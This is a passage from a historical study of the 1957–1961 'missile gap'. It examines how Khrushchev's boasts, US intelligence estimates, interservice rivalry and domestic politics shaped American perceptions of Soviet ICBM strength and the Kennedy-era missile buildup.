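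The panel took its figures from the intelligence agencies and admitted that they had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. Some of its alarm was well founded, because it concerned a weakness in American forces that would have existed even if Khrushchev had never mentioned rockets. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that the panel's director, Robert Sprague, told President Eisenhower privately how few bombers could have taken off in time on one recent day.

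Eisenhower thanked the panel and urged his advisers to avoid both panic and complacency. He said that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but that Americans could not. He added that it would be interesting to see how long the morning's discussion stayed secret.

The report stayed secret for about six weeks. In late November, after the press asked about the panel, the White House confirmed that it existed, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences*. On 20 December Chalmers Roberts of the Washington Post published most of the recommendations. Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, denied some of what newspapers were printing and insisted that "the report says just the opposite" (The Press, 1957).

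According to National Security Council minutes from January 1958, Vice President Nixon complained that the published accounts were "fantastically worse" than the report. He saw no great harm in releasing the recommendations, but he wanted to withhold the panel's timetable of relative strength because of its effect on allies. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, opposed releasing any version, and the text stayed classified until 1973. The withheld timetable was partly reassuring, since the panel believed that the United States could at the time make a decisive attack on the Soviet Union and that Soviet bombers were as vulnerable to surprise attack as American ones.

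The leak added little to what Congress knew about Soviet weapons. Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, found that, with limited exceptions, the report contained no significant statement about Soviet capabilities that he had not already made in his November Senate testimony. The panel added a date for the danger and very expensive proposals. Eisenhower declined to fund most of them, so his opponents could accuse him of ignoring a secret expert warning.

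### Who gained from high numbers

The Air Force operated the American bombers and would operate the land-based ICBMs. Every extra Soviet missile was a reason to build more American ones, both to survive an attack and to hit Soviet launchers. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of American nuclear strategists, made this point at a forum recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The Army had no long-range nuclear force to expand, and its estimates of Soviet missiles were low, as were the Navy's.

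The Air Force, Army and Navy had all heard the same speeches from Khrushchev, but their forecasts of Soviet missile strength were very different. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the affair, the Air Force in 1960 expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50.

Kaplan also traces the forecast of 500 missiles to an earlier scare about bombers. In the mid-1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be building them that fast. Most analysts still believed that Moscow wanted a force able to disarm the United States, so they concluded that it had switched from bombers to missiles and kept the figure of 500. If Kaplan is right, they based the number more on a belief about Soviet aims than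 on evidence about either weapon.

The Air Force was less united than this account suggests. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command until 1957 and then became the Air Force's vice chief of staff, consistently ranked ballistic missiles last among its funding priorities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* (2013) quotes him dismissing ICBMs as "political and psychological weapons". General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile programme, told senators that the country should build more of them, according to Time's *Defense Atlas at the Gap*. But both men could use the prospect of a large Soviet missile force, Schriever to ask for missiles and LeMay to ask for more money to keep his bombers ready and get them through Soviet defences.

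Missile manufacturers had an interest too. Thomas Lanphier was a vice president of Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM. He had earlier worked for Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who was now a Democratic senator and a likely candidate for president. Time reported that Eisenhower privately suspected overzealous missile makers of stirring up demands for bigger programmes, and it offered Lanphier as an example.

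### Symington's arithmetic

In August 1958 Symington and Lanphier went to the CIA to tell Allen Dulles that his figures were too low. When Dulles asked where they had got theirs, they replied, "From your own and other elements of the national intelligence system." *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, written later that month, describes the dispute. Dulles counted six Soviet ICBM test launches, while one of Symington's sources reported about 55 long-range firings and the other about 80.

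The CIA expected the Soviet Union to go from those six launches to 500 operational missiles in two or three years, while the United States planned about a hundred test flights before it had even 64 Atlas missiles in service. Symington noticed this contradiction and concluded that the CIA must have missed most of the Soviet tests. He could equally have concluded, correctly, that the forecast of 500 was far too high.

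Eisenhower met Symington at the end of August. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he said that junior intelligence officers heard scraps of reports, many of doubtful reliability, without seeing the full evaluation. He also reminded Symington that the inflated bomber forecasts of two years earlier had led to mistakes in American programmes.

Symington's letter partly supports the domestic explanation, because it shows an arms manufacturer's executive helping a senator use leaked intelligence to press for more missiles. But it also undermines that explanation, because Symington was exaggerating a danger that the government's own analysts had already exaggerated. The CIA's official forecast already implied a gap, since the United States planned only 120 to 130 ICBMs by 1962.

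The press published higher numbers. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in October 1959 that, according to "classified intelligence", the Soviet Union would have as many as 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 for the United States. The historian Timothy Naftali said at the JFK Library forum that the Air Force was deliberately leaking its estimates, and that Alsop and others made their case by combining the leaked figures with the wildest assumptions.

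Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, thinks most of the misperception came from a mismatched comparison. Intelligence agencies projected how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* deploy, and journalists and senators compared that figure with the number the United States *planned* to deploy. Hardly any country builds everything it can, so this method would have shown a gap with almost any industrial power.

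In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new figures described what the Soviet Union probably would build. This was a sensible correction, but it lowered the estimated threat in an election year, and Symington accused the administration of manipulating intelligence to mislead the public. According to the historian John Prados, when Dulles, the head of the CIA, refused to discuss the new estimate with senators, Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. Dulles did, and the next day's New York Times reported that he had conceded a Soviet lead of three to one, at a time when the Soviet Union had one launch pad in service at Plesetsk.

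### What Kennedy said and what he knew

In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy took the idea of a "gap" from General James Gavin, who had recently retired from the Army. Kennedy expected the worst years to be 1960 to 1964, when the Soviet Union would have several times as many missiles as the United States.

He proposed a rough formula for deterrence that compared two sums. The first was Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and American vulnerability, and the second was American retaliatory power, American defences and Soviet vulnerability. The United States was safe only while the first sum was no larger than the second, and he thought the first would soon be much larger. He warned that the Soviet Union might then attack, or more probably use its missiles as a shield for subversion, small wars and the blackmail of American allies.

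As evidence for the gap, he cited Gavin's judgement, successful Soviet tests and the slow progress of American programmes. He blamed the lag on Eisenhower's cost-saving, reading out presidential phrases such as "maximum safety at minimum cost". People who wanted quite different things could all use the gap as an argument, and he asked for more than missiles. He also wanted more ships and aircraft to move troops, and he quoted Gavin's complaint about cuts in Army manpower.

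Kennedy kept to the theme as a presidential candidate, telling television viewers in October 1960 that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

Dulles had briefed Kennedy on 23 July for just over two hours. Day reconstructs the meeting from a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower. They covered Soviet missiles and long-range bombers along with Berlin, Cuba, the Congo and much else. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles said that this was a question for the Defense Department, and Kennedy said he hoped to see Gates. Dulles would discuss only Soviet forces, though measuring a gap required figures for both sides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Strategic Air Command also briefed Kennedy during the campaign.

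Day concludes that Kennedy knew about the intelligence after July 1960, contrary to a common story that nobody told him the truth until he became president. But Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force, because nobody could yet rule out missiles in the unphotographed parts of the Soviet Union.

The historian Christopher Preble is harsher. According to AbeBooks's summary of his book, he argues that Kennedy won the election largely because he could exploit fears of the gap, and that his administration then kept the myth alive to justify a military buildup. The claim about the election is hard to test. Kennedy won the popular vote by fewer than 120,000 votes out of nearly 69 million, so almost any issue that helped him could have been decisive.

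Preble also writes that Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who had served on the Gaither panel, told Kennedy after the election that the gap was a fiction. Kennedy answered with a single expletive, "delivered more in anger than in relief". His anger suggests that he had believed at least some of his own claims, although he may just have been angry about the embarrassment to come. The evidence best fits the view that Kennedy knew experts disagreed about the numbers and campaigned on the high ones.

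In a secretly recorded conversation, President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, blamed the myth of the missile gap on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy said, to laughter, that he was one of those who had spread it.

### Why Eisenhower did not answer

Eisenhower was best placed to correct the error. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no deployed ICBMs. But the flights violated Soviet airspace, and Kaplan says that nobody in Congress knew about them. To use the photographs publicly, Eisenhower would have had to admit to the flights and probably end them. An Air Force officer who leaked an alarming estimate took a much smaller risk. Newspapers therefore received the alarming estimates but not the U-2 evidence against them.

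Eisenhower denied that the country was in danger, but he could not say how he knew. Senators who had seen leaked estimates thought he was lying or out of touch.

Eisenhower had weaker evidence than the usual account claims when it says he had proof and kept it to himself. Bird and Bird point out that he stopped the reconnaissance flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of hopes for arms control and Soviet protests. The planes had photographed the main test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might have put missiles. In August 1959 an expert panel led by Hyland advised the CIA that high-altitude photography was the only reliable way to find the sites, and asked for more coverage of railway lines in the northern Urals (Hyland, 1959).

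Eisenhower could disprove the missile gap only by showing that there were no missiles anywhere in a country as vast as the Soviet Union. Kaplan recalled Air Force intelligence officers showing a slide of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggesting that it could hide an ICBM.

The U-2 flights were no longer secret after the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, but Eisenhower still could not settle the argument during the autumn campaign. In August the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures than all the U-2 flights together, but satellites did not cover enough of the Soviet Union to convince the doubters until 1961. If Eisenhower had published everything he had in October 1960, LeMay could have answered that the missiles were in areas not yet photographed.

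Naftali connects this frustration with Eisenhower's farewell address of January 1961, in which he warned Americans about the influence of a "military-industrial complex".

### What Moscow supplied

Symington and Alsop could put forward high estimates of Soviet missiles because the Soviet government let almost nobody check them. Stalin and his successors closed most of the country to foreigners, and Khrushchev refused mutual inspection from the air. Khrushchev's boasts then made the high estimates seem credible, since a columnist who predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles was taking the Soviet leader at his word. In 1959, some CIA analysts also accepted as fact his claim that mass production had begun.

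Soviet behaviour also contributed to the alarm. Naftali emphasises that Moscow was acting over Berlin as though it were ahead in missiles. Without good reconnaissance photographs, a president would have taken a great risk by telling the public that a nuclear-armed adversary was bluffing.

Khrushchev could also have foreseen who would use his claims, because American alarm over the 1955 air display had already shown how an exaggerated Soviet force could help the U.S. Air Force get money. According to Prados, Moscow had a spy, U.S. Army officer William Whalen, with access to the American estimates, but Prados does not show that Khrushchev adjusted his speeches in response.

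In a democracy with competing armed services, a free press and regular elections, somebody will usually gain from believing a rival's boast, and the government that makes the boast cannot choose who. Khrushchev wanted to strengthen Americans who would make concessions over Berlin, but he also strengthened those who wanted to sell Atlas missiles. The domestic explanation therefore does not excuse the bluff and, if anything, describes how one could lead to an arms race in a country like the United States.

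Secrecy and Sputnik might have been enough to alarm Americans without any Soviet boasting. The domestic explanation predicts that they would have been, but the bluff explanation does not.

If Khrushchev's claims caused the alarm, American estimates should have risen after the main ones, above all the "serial production" speech of February 1959, and analysts should have cited them as reasons. If Americans alarmed themselves, the forecasts should have been high before November 1958 and should have changed afterwards with new evidence and methods. The services should also have disagreed in ways that suited their budgets, as they did in 1960.

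If the domestic explanation is right, similar scares should also occur when nobody in Moscow is boasting. Thielmann finds several in the later Cold War, when the United States repeatedly set out to close gaps that turned out not to exist. According to Mihalka, Soviet leaders were playing down their strength in those years.

The two explanations differ most in what they predict after American officials stopped believing Khrushchev in 1961. If officials had ordered missiles because of his claims, they had good reason to cancel many of them. Cancelling would have been much harder if the orders came from rivalry between the armed services and from campaign promises, and the final number should then look like a compromise between the White House and the generals.

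## Did Soviet claims raise the American estimates?

Most American forecasts of Soviet ICBM strength fell after Khrushchev began to claim that the missiles were in production, which suggests that his boasts did little to raise them. But the declassified National Intelligence Estimates show analysts using some of his statements, and in 1961 those statements helped keep the forecasts too high.

### Where the figure of 500 came from

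In March 1957 the agencies called their positive intelligence on Soviet missiles "minimal" in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*. They expected the first usable ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. After the August test and the two Sputniks, they brought this date forward by about two years, to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

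They explained their reasoning that December in a special CIA estimate, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They had seen only four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam, two of which had carried the Sputniks. From these they forecast that the Soviets would have up to 10 prototype missiles at first, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10.

Analysts chose the figures of 10 and 500 arbitrarily, as definitions of a "first" and a "substantial" capability. They asked whether the Soviet economy could support a force of 500. Such a force would require a peak output of about 40 missiles a month and more than 700 missiles in all, because crews would use up many in tests and training. Fifty bases with five launchers each would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, depending mostly on how well the bases could withstand a nearby explosion. The analysts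 concluded that the Soviet Union could afford such a force, but said they had no evidence it was planning to build one.

Soviet statements did influence this estimate. Apart from the length of the test range, they were the only information about how far the first missiles had flown. The analysts believed them because earlier statements of this kind "have generally been based on actual performance or assured capability". They also worked out the power of the Soviet rockets partly from the satellite weights Moscow announced. These announcements were broadly true, which gave Khrushchev a record of honesty he could later exploit.

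The agencies repeated the forecast in August 1958, with slightly later dates. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, as printed by the State Department's Office of the Historian, states in a footnote that the figures of 100 and 500 "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". The figures measured what Soviet industry could do, but people could easily repeat them without the footnote.

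### The forecasts in order

| Date | Main forecast | Dissents |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959; 100 a year later; 500 two or at most three years after the first 10 | Army: a shorter-range missile at first. Joint Staff: ICBM flight tests have not yet begun |
| August 1958 | 10 prototype missiles in 1959; 100 missiles in 1960; 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest | None in the conclusions |
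| *November 1958* | *Khrushchev begins to claim ICBM production* | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961; 250–350 in mid-1962; 350–450 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: about 140 in mid-1961. Air Force: 185 in mid-1961, 385 in mid-1962, 640 in mid-1963 |
| August 1960 | Head of the CIA: 400 launchers by mid-1963 | Air Force: 700. Army and Navy: 200. State Department and Joint Staff: between 400 and 700 |
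| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers now; 150–300 in mid-1963 | Air Force: at least 120 now. State Department: 75–125 now. Army and Navy: "a few" now |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers now; 75–125 in mid-1963 | Air Force: about 50 now, 250 in mid-1963 |

The first two estimates counted missiles and the later ones counted launchers, so the drop from 500 to 140–200 looks larger than it was. The February 1960 estimate, which the Office of the Historian prints as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, gave both counts. It forecast 50 Soviet missiles in mid-1960, 175 to 270 in mid-1961, and 325 to 450 in mid-1962. The 1958 estimate had allowed for 100 some time in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The forecasts therefore fell, though they did not collapse, during the fifteen months in which Khrushchev claimed production, then serial production, then a stockpile.

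The American estimates from 1960 onwards are best compared by their forecasts for mid-1963. The main figure was about 400 launchers in both 1960 estimates, then 150 to 300 in June 1961 and 75 to 125 that September. The Soviet Union actually had 91 in mid-1963, according to a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint. Khrushchev was still claiming superiority in the autumn of 1960, so the forecasts fell most steeply after his boasts had peaked.

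The Air Force moved the other way during 1960, raising its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700. Its intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build whatever that took. He based this on Soviet doctrine, history and behaviour, and did not need Khrushchev's production claims to make the case.

The other agencies lowered their forecasts mainly because the Soviet Union was testing so few missiles. In 1957 they had expected it to reach three or four ICBM tests a month. Hyland's expert panel expected 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there were only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", and the agencies stopped describing it as a possible crash effort. Most analysts gave the test record more weight than Khrushchev's words when the two conflicted.

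### From "could" to "would"

The estimates fell between 1958 and 1960 partly because the agencies switched from estimating what the Soviet Union *could* deploy to what it probably *would*, a change Gates described to Congress in January 1960. Dulles gave senators a more careful account a week later, saying that the agencies had relied on more evidence about Soviet decisions as well as a new standard.

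Factories, railways and workers limit how many missiles a government can build, but analysts also need to know how many it wants. In February 1960 American analysts tried to infer this from the American targets that Soviet planners would have to destroy. They calculated that 400 to 500 Soviet missiles ready on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably cripple the American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. But some bombers would already be in the air, and submarines and aircraft carriers would be at sea. The analysts doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for a crash programme that still left them open to retaliation, and they saw no sign of one.

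This explained why the number should be below 400, but gave no good reason for choosing 140 to 200. According to the history in Bird and Bird, analysts tied the low end to the output of one factory and the high end to that of two. So the new estimate still depended on production capacity, even though it was meant to predict what the Soviet Union would actually do.

Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, also wanted the old kind of estimate. In a June 1961 dissent, he put the probable force at 75 to 125 launchers but said it could be as large as 200. He argued that a president deciding how to protect his bombers needs to know the largest force he cannot rule out. This was sensible advice as long as nobody later mistook the larger number for a forecast, as many people had done with the 500.

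The shift also gave Khrushchev's statements more influence, because he was one of the few available sources on what Soviet leaders intended, whereas nothing he said could change how many missiles Soviet industry was able to make.

### What analysts made of "serial production"

In 1959, CIA analysts including Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow took the production claim as fact. Proctor and Inlow reviewed a study of Soviet missile statements that June.

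The agencies were more cautious in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* that November (1959). They noted that "serial production" could mean different things and that Khrushchev might be using the phrase as a Cold War tactic. They had no hard evidence that production had begun and had found no operational launch site. But a factory would need only 12 to 18 months to prepare, and enough time had passed for that, so "for planning purposes" they assumed that about 10 production missiles would be ready by 1 January 1960.

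The Soviets had at most one launch pad on that date, so even this cautious figure was too high. But the assumed date was close to the real one, so it is hard to say that Khrushchev had misled the Americans about timing.

A later update, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, still listed production and deployment among the serious gaps in American knowledge. By August 1960 the agencies had nevertheless concluded that serial production "probably began in early 1959" (*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, Office of the Historian), although they had no direct evidence of how many missiles were being built. The Army's intelligence chief objected that there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was making more ICBMs than it needed for tests.

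### The missiles from one factory

The clearest evidence that Khrushchev's claim affected the estimates comes from June 1961. In an annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), analysts estimated how many missiles one factory might have made by then.

1. **Start date.** They put the start of production in early 1959. They had signs that factories in Kuibyshev had joined the programme shortly before January 1959, when Khrushchev announced serial production.
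2. **Monthly rate.** They judged that one large factory could efficiently make 10 to 15 of these very big missiles a month, after building up for about 18 months.
3. **Total output.** If production climbed steadily, the factory would make 90 to 135 missiles by mid-1960. Another year at full speed would add 120 to 180, for a total of 210 to 315. The annex gives this as 200 to 300.
4. **Missiles left for the force.** After subtracting those used for tests and space launches, they arrived at 125 to 200 operational missiles by mid-1961.

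Only the start date had much evidence behind it. The analysts could not say which factory was making the missile, and nobody had counted finished missiles leaving a factory. They based the monthly rate on the size of the missile and normal Soviet manufacturing practice, so it was an estimate of what an efficient factory could make. The same evidence was consistent with a factory that worked up to two missiles a month. That factory would have made about 40 by mid-1961, and tests and space launches could have used up most of them.

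The analysts admitted that their evidence was too weak for a firm estimate and that the true number could be higher or lower. They had also cut their assumed peak production rate by more than 60 per cent from the 40 missiles a month they used in 1957. Khrushchev made all his production claims between the 1957 calculation and this one.

The annex also assumed three missiles for every two launchers, plus about two months' production on its way to the bases. On those assumptions, 125 to 200 missiles would supply about 70 to 113 launchers, close to the main estimate of 50 to 100. But the analysts instead based that estimate on their "sense of the tempo" of the programme and a guess at how many sites they had missed, because they thought launch sites took longer to build than missiles. The factory calculation made the guess look more reasonable than it was, because it suggested that plenty of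 missiles were waiting for launchers.

### Three hundred missiles and "idle talk"

The same annex drew on Khrushchev's private remarks. In late 1960 he told important officials from allied communist countries that 300 missiles were enough to "destroy" the United States and 200 were enough for Europe. The analysts also looked again at the 30 billion rubles he had mentioned to Western visitors in 1959 and found that it could pay for several hundred long-range missile launchers.

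The American analysts knew that the figure of 300 could refer to missiles in stock, missiles ready to fire, or missiles that reached their targets. But they took it as confirmation that Soviet leaders had studied how many ICBMs they needed, and that Khrushchev considered 300 a formidable force. They then judged that the Soviet Union was building towards "several hundred" launchers, and forecast 200 to 400 by mid-1964.

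Analysts understandably trusted the remark because Khrushchev had not addressed it to Americans, but he also had reasons to impress his allies, and he had already exaggerated his missile strength to Gomułka in 1958. The remark also did not indicate how many missiles he had. Analysts' earlier forecasts had already assumed a force of several hundred, so at most the remark made that assumption harder to drop.

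A footnote on the same page of the annex contained much better information, from clandestine reports of comments by several senior Soviet officers connected with missiles. The officers said the government exaggerated each success to support the pretence that it had "hundreds" of ICBMs and so impress the West. They said this was only "idle talk" for the present, although they expected the Soviet Union to have such a force eventually.

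So the agencies had a direct report of the bluff three months before they gave up the high numbers. They printed it below an estimate of 50 to 100 launchers. They had some reason for caution, since a few officers could be wrong, and a government that wanted to hide a large force might spread this story.

### Searching for launch sites

By the spring of 1960 a joint working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have put ICBMs. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam. It rated four other places, including Plesetsk, "possible" and none "probable".

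Inlow had asked American contractors what a large missile programme involves. He calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Analysts should have seen some trace of this, but they had not.

The Army's intelligence chief argued in August 1960 that the failure to find missile sites was important evidence, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart believed that the missiles were there and that Soviet secrecy had hidden them. By that reasoning, an unsuccessful search could not lower the estimate. In June 1961 he counted six areas with reasonably good evidence of deployment and about 20 more under study. Some of these might turn out to be mistakes, he wrote, but "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them".

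The Army and Navy came much closer to the truth with their estimate of "a few" launchers, but they were partly lucky. They thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union had built an ICBM base at Plesetsk in 1957–1959. Most of the other agencies correctly believed that Plesetsk was operational, but they also wrongly counted a base at Polyarny Ural, where the Soviet Union had abandoned construction in 1959.

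Everyone in this argument had heard the same Soviet boasts. They disagreed mostly about what to conclude from searching part of a closed country and finding nothing.

### U-2s, satellites and a spy

The U-2s gave good evidence about the missile but covered too little of the country to show how many the Soviets had. One flew over Tyuratam two days after the Soviet announcement of August 1957 and photographed the launch site. Later pictures of the test range helped analysts see that an operational base would need a railway and large fixed buildings. Francis Gary Powers, the pilot shot down in May 1960, was due to fly over Plesetsk and Yurya, another suspected site. The CIA history in Bird and Bird concludes that his pictures would have identified the launch facilities at both.

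The Corona satellites replaced the planes. They took less detailed pictures of much larger areas and returned the film to earth in capsules. The first successful mission, in August 1960, found no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. The next mission with usable pictures, in December, was the first to photograph an ICBM site. Better pictures in June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes.

Those discoveries helped lower the estimate, because analysts now knew what a Soviet missile base looked like. The new sites closely resembled launch areas at the test range, so analysts could look for the same layout elsewhere and rule out many suspected sites. By September they believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. If there had been 100 launchers, analysts would probably have found many of them there.

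The spy was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who first met British and American officers in April 1961. In a report dated 16 May, he described the missile gap as a hoax. He said that Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a tremendous ICBM programme that hardly existed, but that the whole Soviet economy was working towards a real one. The "idle talk" footnote from the following month contains both points, so Penkovsky was probably its source.

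Neither kind of evidence would have been enough alone. Penkovsky might have been mistaken or planted, and the satellites had missed almost half of the likely territory. The two together were convincing, partly because there was also evidence of why the Soviet Union had so few missiles. It was testing two new ICBMs in 1961, so its leaders had good reason not to build many of the old ones.

In early September 1961 General Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, told the White House in a memorandum for President Kennedy that the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). He added that Soviet leaders had relied heavily on their space achievements to make their claims of great ICBM strength believable.

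The National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September made the correction official, with a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The low figure allowed for a small salvo from the test range and perhaps Plesetsk, and the high figure included a few bases that the satellites might have missed. Only the Air Force dissented, and it had cut its figure for the current force from at least 120 launchers to about 50.

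### How much the boasts added

The Soviet tests and Sputnik had the largest identifiable effect, bringing the expected date of the first ICBMs forward by about two years. Nothing Khrushchev said afterwards moved the main forecast up as much. Secrecy then made it very hard for analysts to correct the forecast, even when they found no missiles.

The production claim affected the factory calculation mainly through the start date. If analysts had assumed that production began in January 1960 instead of January 1959, they would have calculated only 90 to 135 missiles by mid-1961 for the same factory, less than half as many. But they had separate signs of activity in Kuibyshev, and the claim was roughly true, since a factory there did build the missile in series. Their worst mistake was in the monthly production rate, which Khrushchev had never stated.

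The dissents suggest an upper limit to the effect of the boasts. If every agency would have agreed with the Army and Navy without the boasts, the main estimate in June 1961 would have been "a few" launchers instead of 50 to 100, and the August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 would have been 200 instead of 400. The true effect was probably much smaller, because the agencies also disagreed about Plesetsk, Soviet aims and how much a closed country could hide. The boasts may have kept the estimates high for some months longer than the other evidence justified, but the Americans would still have forecast 500 missiles if Khrushchev had said nothing.

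## Did fear of a gap produce the American buildup?

President Kennedy had already enlarged the American missile programme by the time the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to 10–25 launchers on 21 September 1961. About two days later his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had a draft plan for 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles by mid-1967. The United States ended up with those numbers. The plan did not shrink once the gap was gone, though it should have if Americans were building to close a gap.

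### What Eisenhower had already ordered

The United States had started work on all its main long-range missiles of this period before Khrushchev first claimed, in November 1958, that the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs. Atlas and Titan, both large ICBMs, were in development before Sputnik, as was Polaris, a smaller missile that a submerged submarine could fire. Work on Minuteman began early in 1958. It burned solid fuel, so crews could leave it ready in an underground silo and launch it at very short notice.

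The production claims therefore cannot explain why the United States had these weapons, but they might explain how many it bought. The planned numbers rose steeply under Eisenhower. In November 1957 his government planned 80 ICBMs. By January 1961 it wanted 19 Polaris submarines, and 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, for a total of 304. Eisenhower had also ordered more than a hundred each of the Atlas and Titan missiles.

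Eisenhower never accepted that the country was in danger, so his own fear is a poor explanation for this growth. The growth came partly from the low price of the new missile, the Minuteman. McNamara later put the five-year cost of a Minuteman in a silo at about $5.5 million, roughly a quarter of the newest Titan's. But Eisenhower was also under political pressure over the gap, and the two causes are hard to separate.

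### Kennedy's first changes

In his State of the Union address at the end of January 1961, days after taking office, Kennedy said he had ordered "prompt action to accelerate our entire missile program", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *first hundred days new frontier* (1961). Three days later McNamara told reporters that Polaris would arrive nine to ten months early.

On 20 February McNamara sent Kennedy a review of the whole defence budget, which the Office of the Historian has published. He asked for about $2 billion on top of $41.8 billion, with slightly over half of the increase for strategic forces and air defence. He wanted to speed up Polaris and build enough factory capacity to double Minuteman production "should this later appear necessary".

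McNamara was worried about how easily an attack could destroy the forces the United States already had. The country relied almost entirely on bombers at about 60 bases, and two-thirds of them were normally unprotected. An attacker could cut off all high-level command by destroying about a dozen sites. McNamara did not justify the buildup by counting Soviet missiles. He wrote that deterrence "does not depend upon a pre-attack comparison of numbers of missiles", except very indirectly.

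In his March *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) wrote that no policy question had concerned him more since he took office. But the changes he requested included cuts. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *March 28, 1961* lists among the changes two fewer Titan squadrons, a new bomber reduced to a research project, and three Minuteman squadrons in silos instead of three on railway cars. By November the government had ordered 600 Minuteman missiles and committed itself to 29 Polaris submarines.

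Kennedy's senior officials may have stopped believing in the gap before he sent the March message. In an interview held by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled concluding in February or March 1961 that the gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off" and favoured the United States. McNamara said something similar to reporters in February, which embarrassed the White House. Gilpatric was speaking many years later and may have remembered being more certain than he was, since the official estimate of current Soviet strength was still 50 to 100 launchers in June. But he and McNamara plainly had doubts about the gap, and they kept enlarging the American force anyway.

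### The goals of September 1961

The table separates the decisions that came before the corrected estimate from those that came after it.

| Date | Decision | Minuteman missiles | Polaris submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | Eisenhower's last goals | 540 by mid-1964 | 19 (304 missiles) |
| January–March 1961 | Kennedy's accelerations | 600 on order by November | 29 committed by November |
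| *21 September 1961* | *US intelligence cuts its estimate to 10–25 Soviet launchers* | | |
| Late September 1961 | McNamara's draft plan | 1,000 by mid-1967 | 41 (656 missiles) |
| August 1963 | Defense Department proposal | 1,200 by mid-1969 | No change proposed |
| 1965–1967 | Final force | 1,000 | 41 (656 missiles) |

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists the planned Minuteman force year by year. For mid-1964, McNamara planned 600 missiles in silos, only 60 more than Eisenhower's goal for the same date. He planned to add most of the extra missiles over the next three years, reaching 900 in silos and 100 on railway cars by mid-1967. Eisenhower's goal of 540 was for mid-1964 only, and nobody knows where he would have stopped.

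The draft partly explains the puzzle, because McNamara was still using older intelligence. He credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 launchers and used the June forecast that it would have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964. His staff had drawn up a list of targets in June and worked on the plan all summer, and they could hardly have redone it in two days. But Kennedy did not settle the budget until the end of the year, when everyone involved had the new figures, and he still followed McNamara's plan on missiles almost entirely.

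### Reasons that survived the correction

McNamara still had a good argument that an American force able to survive an attack would be safer than one that had to take off within minutes of a warning, whatever the Soviet Union had built. This was a strong reason to buy missiles in silos and submarines, but it did not determine how many to buy. The argument also depended on the Soviet threat more than McNamara admitted, since 10 to 25 launchers were far fewer than the 400 to 500 missiles that American analysts thought Moscow would need to cripple the bomber bases.

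McNamara also feared that the Soviet Union, with its large industry, might build many ICBMs by 1965 or 1967, even if it had few at the time. He wrote that the United States had "no intention of letting ourselves be seriously out-numbered", partly because he thought a large Soviet lead would make Moscow more aggressive. Khrushchev's conduct over Berlin must have made that easy to believe.

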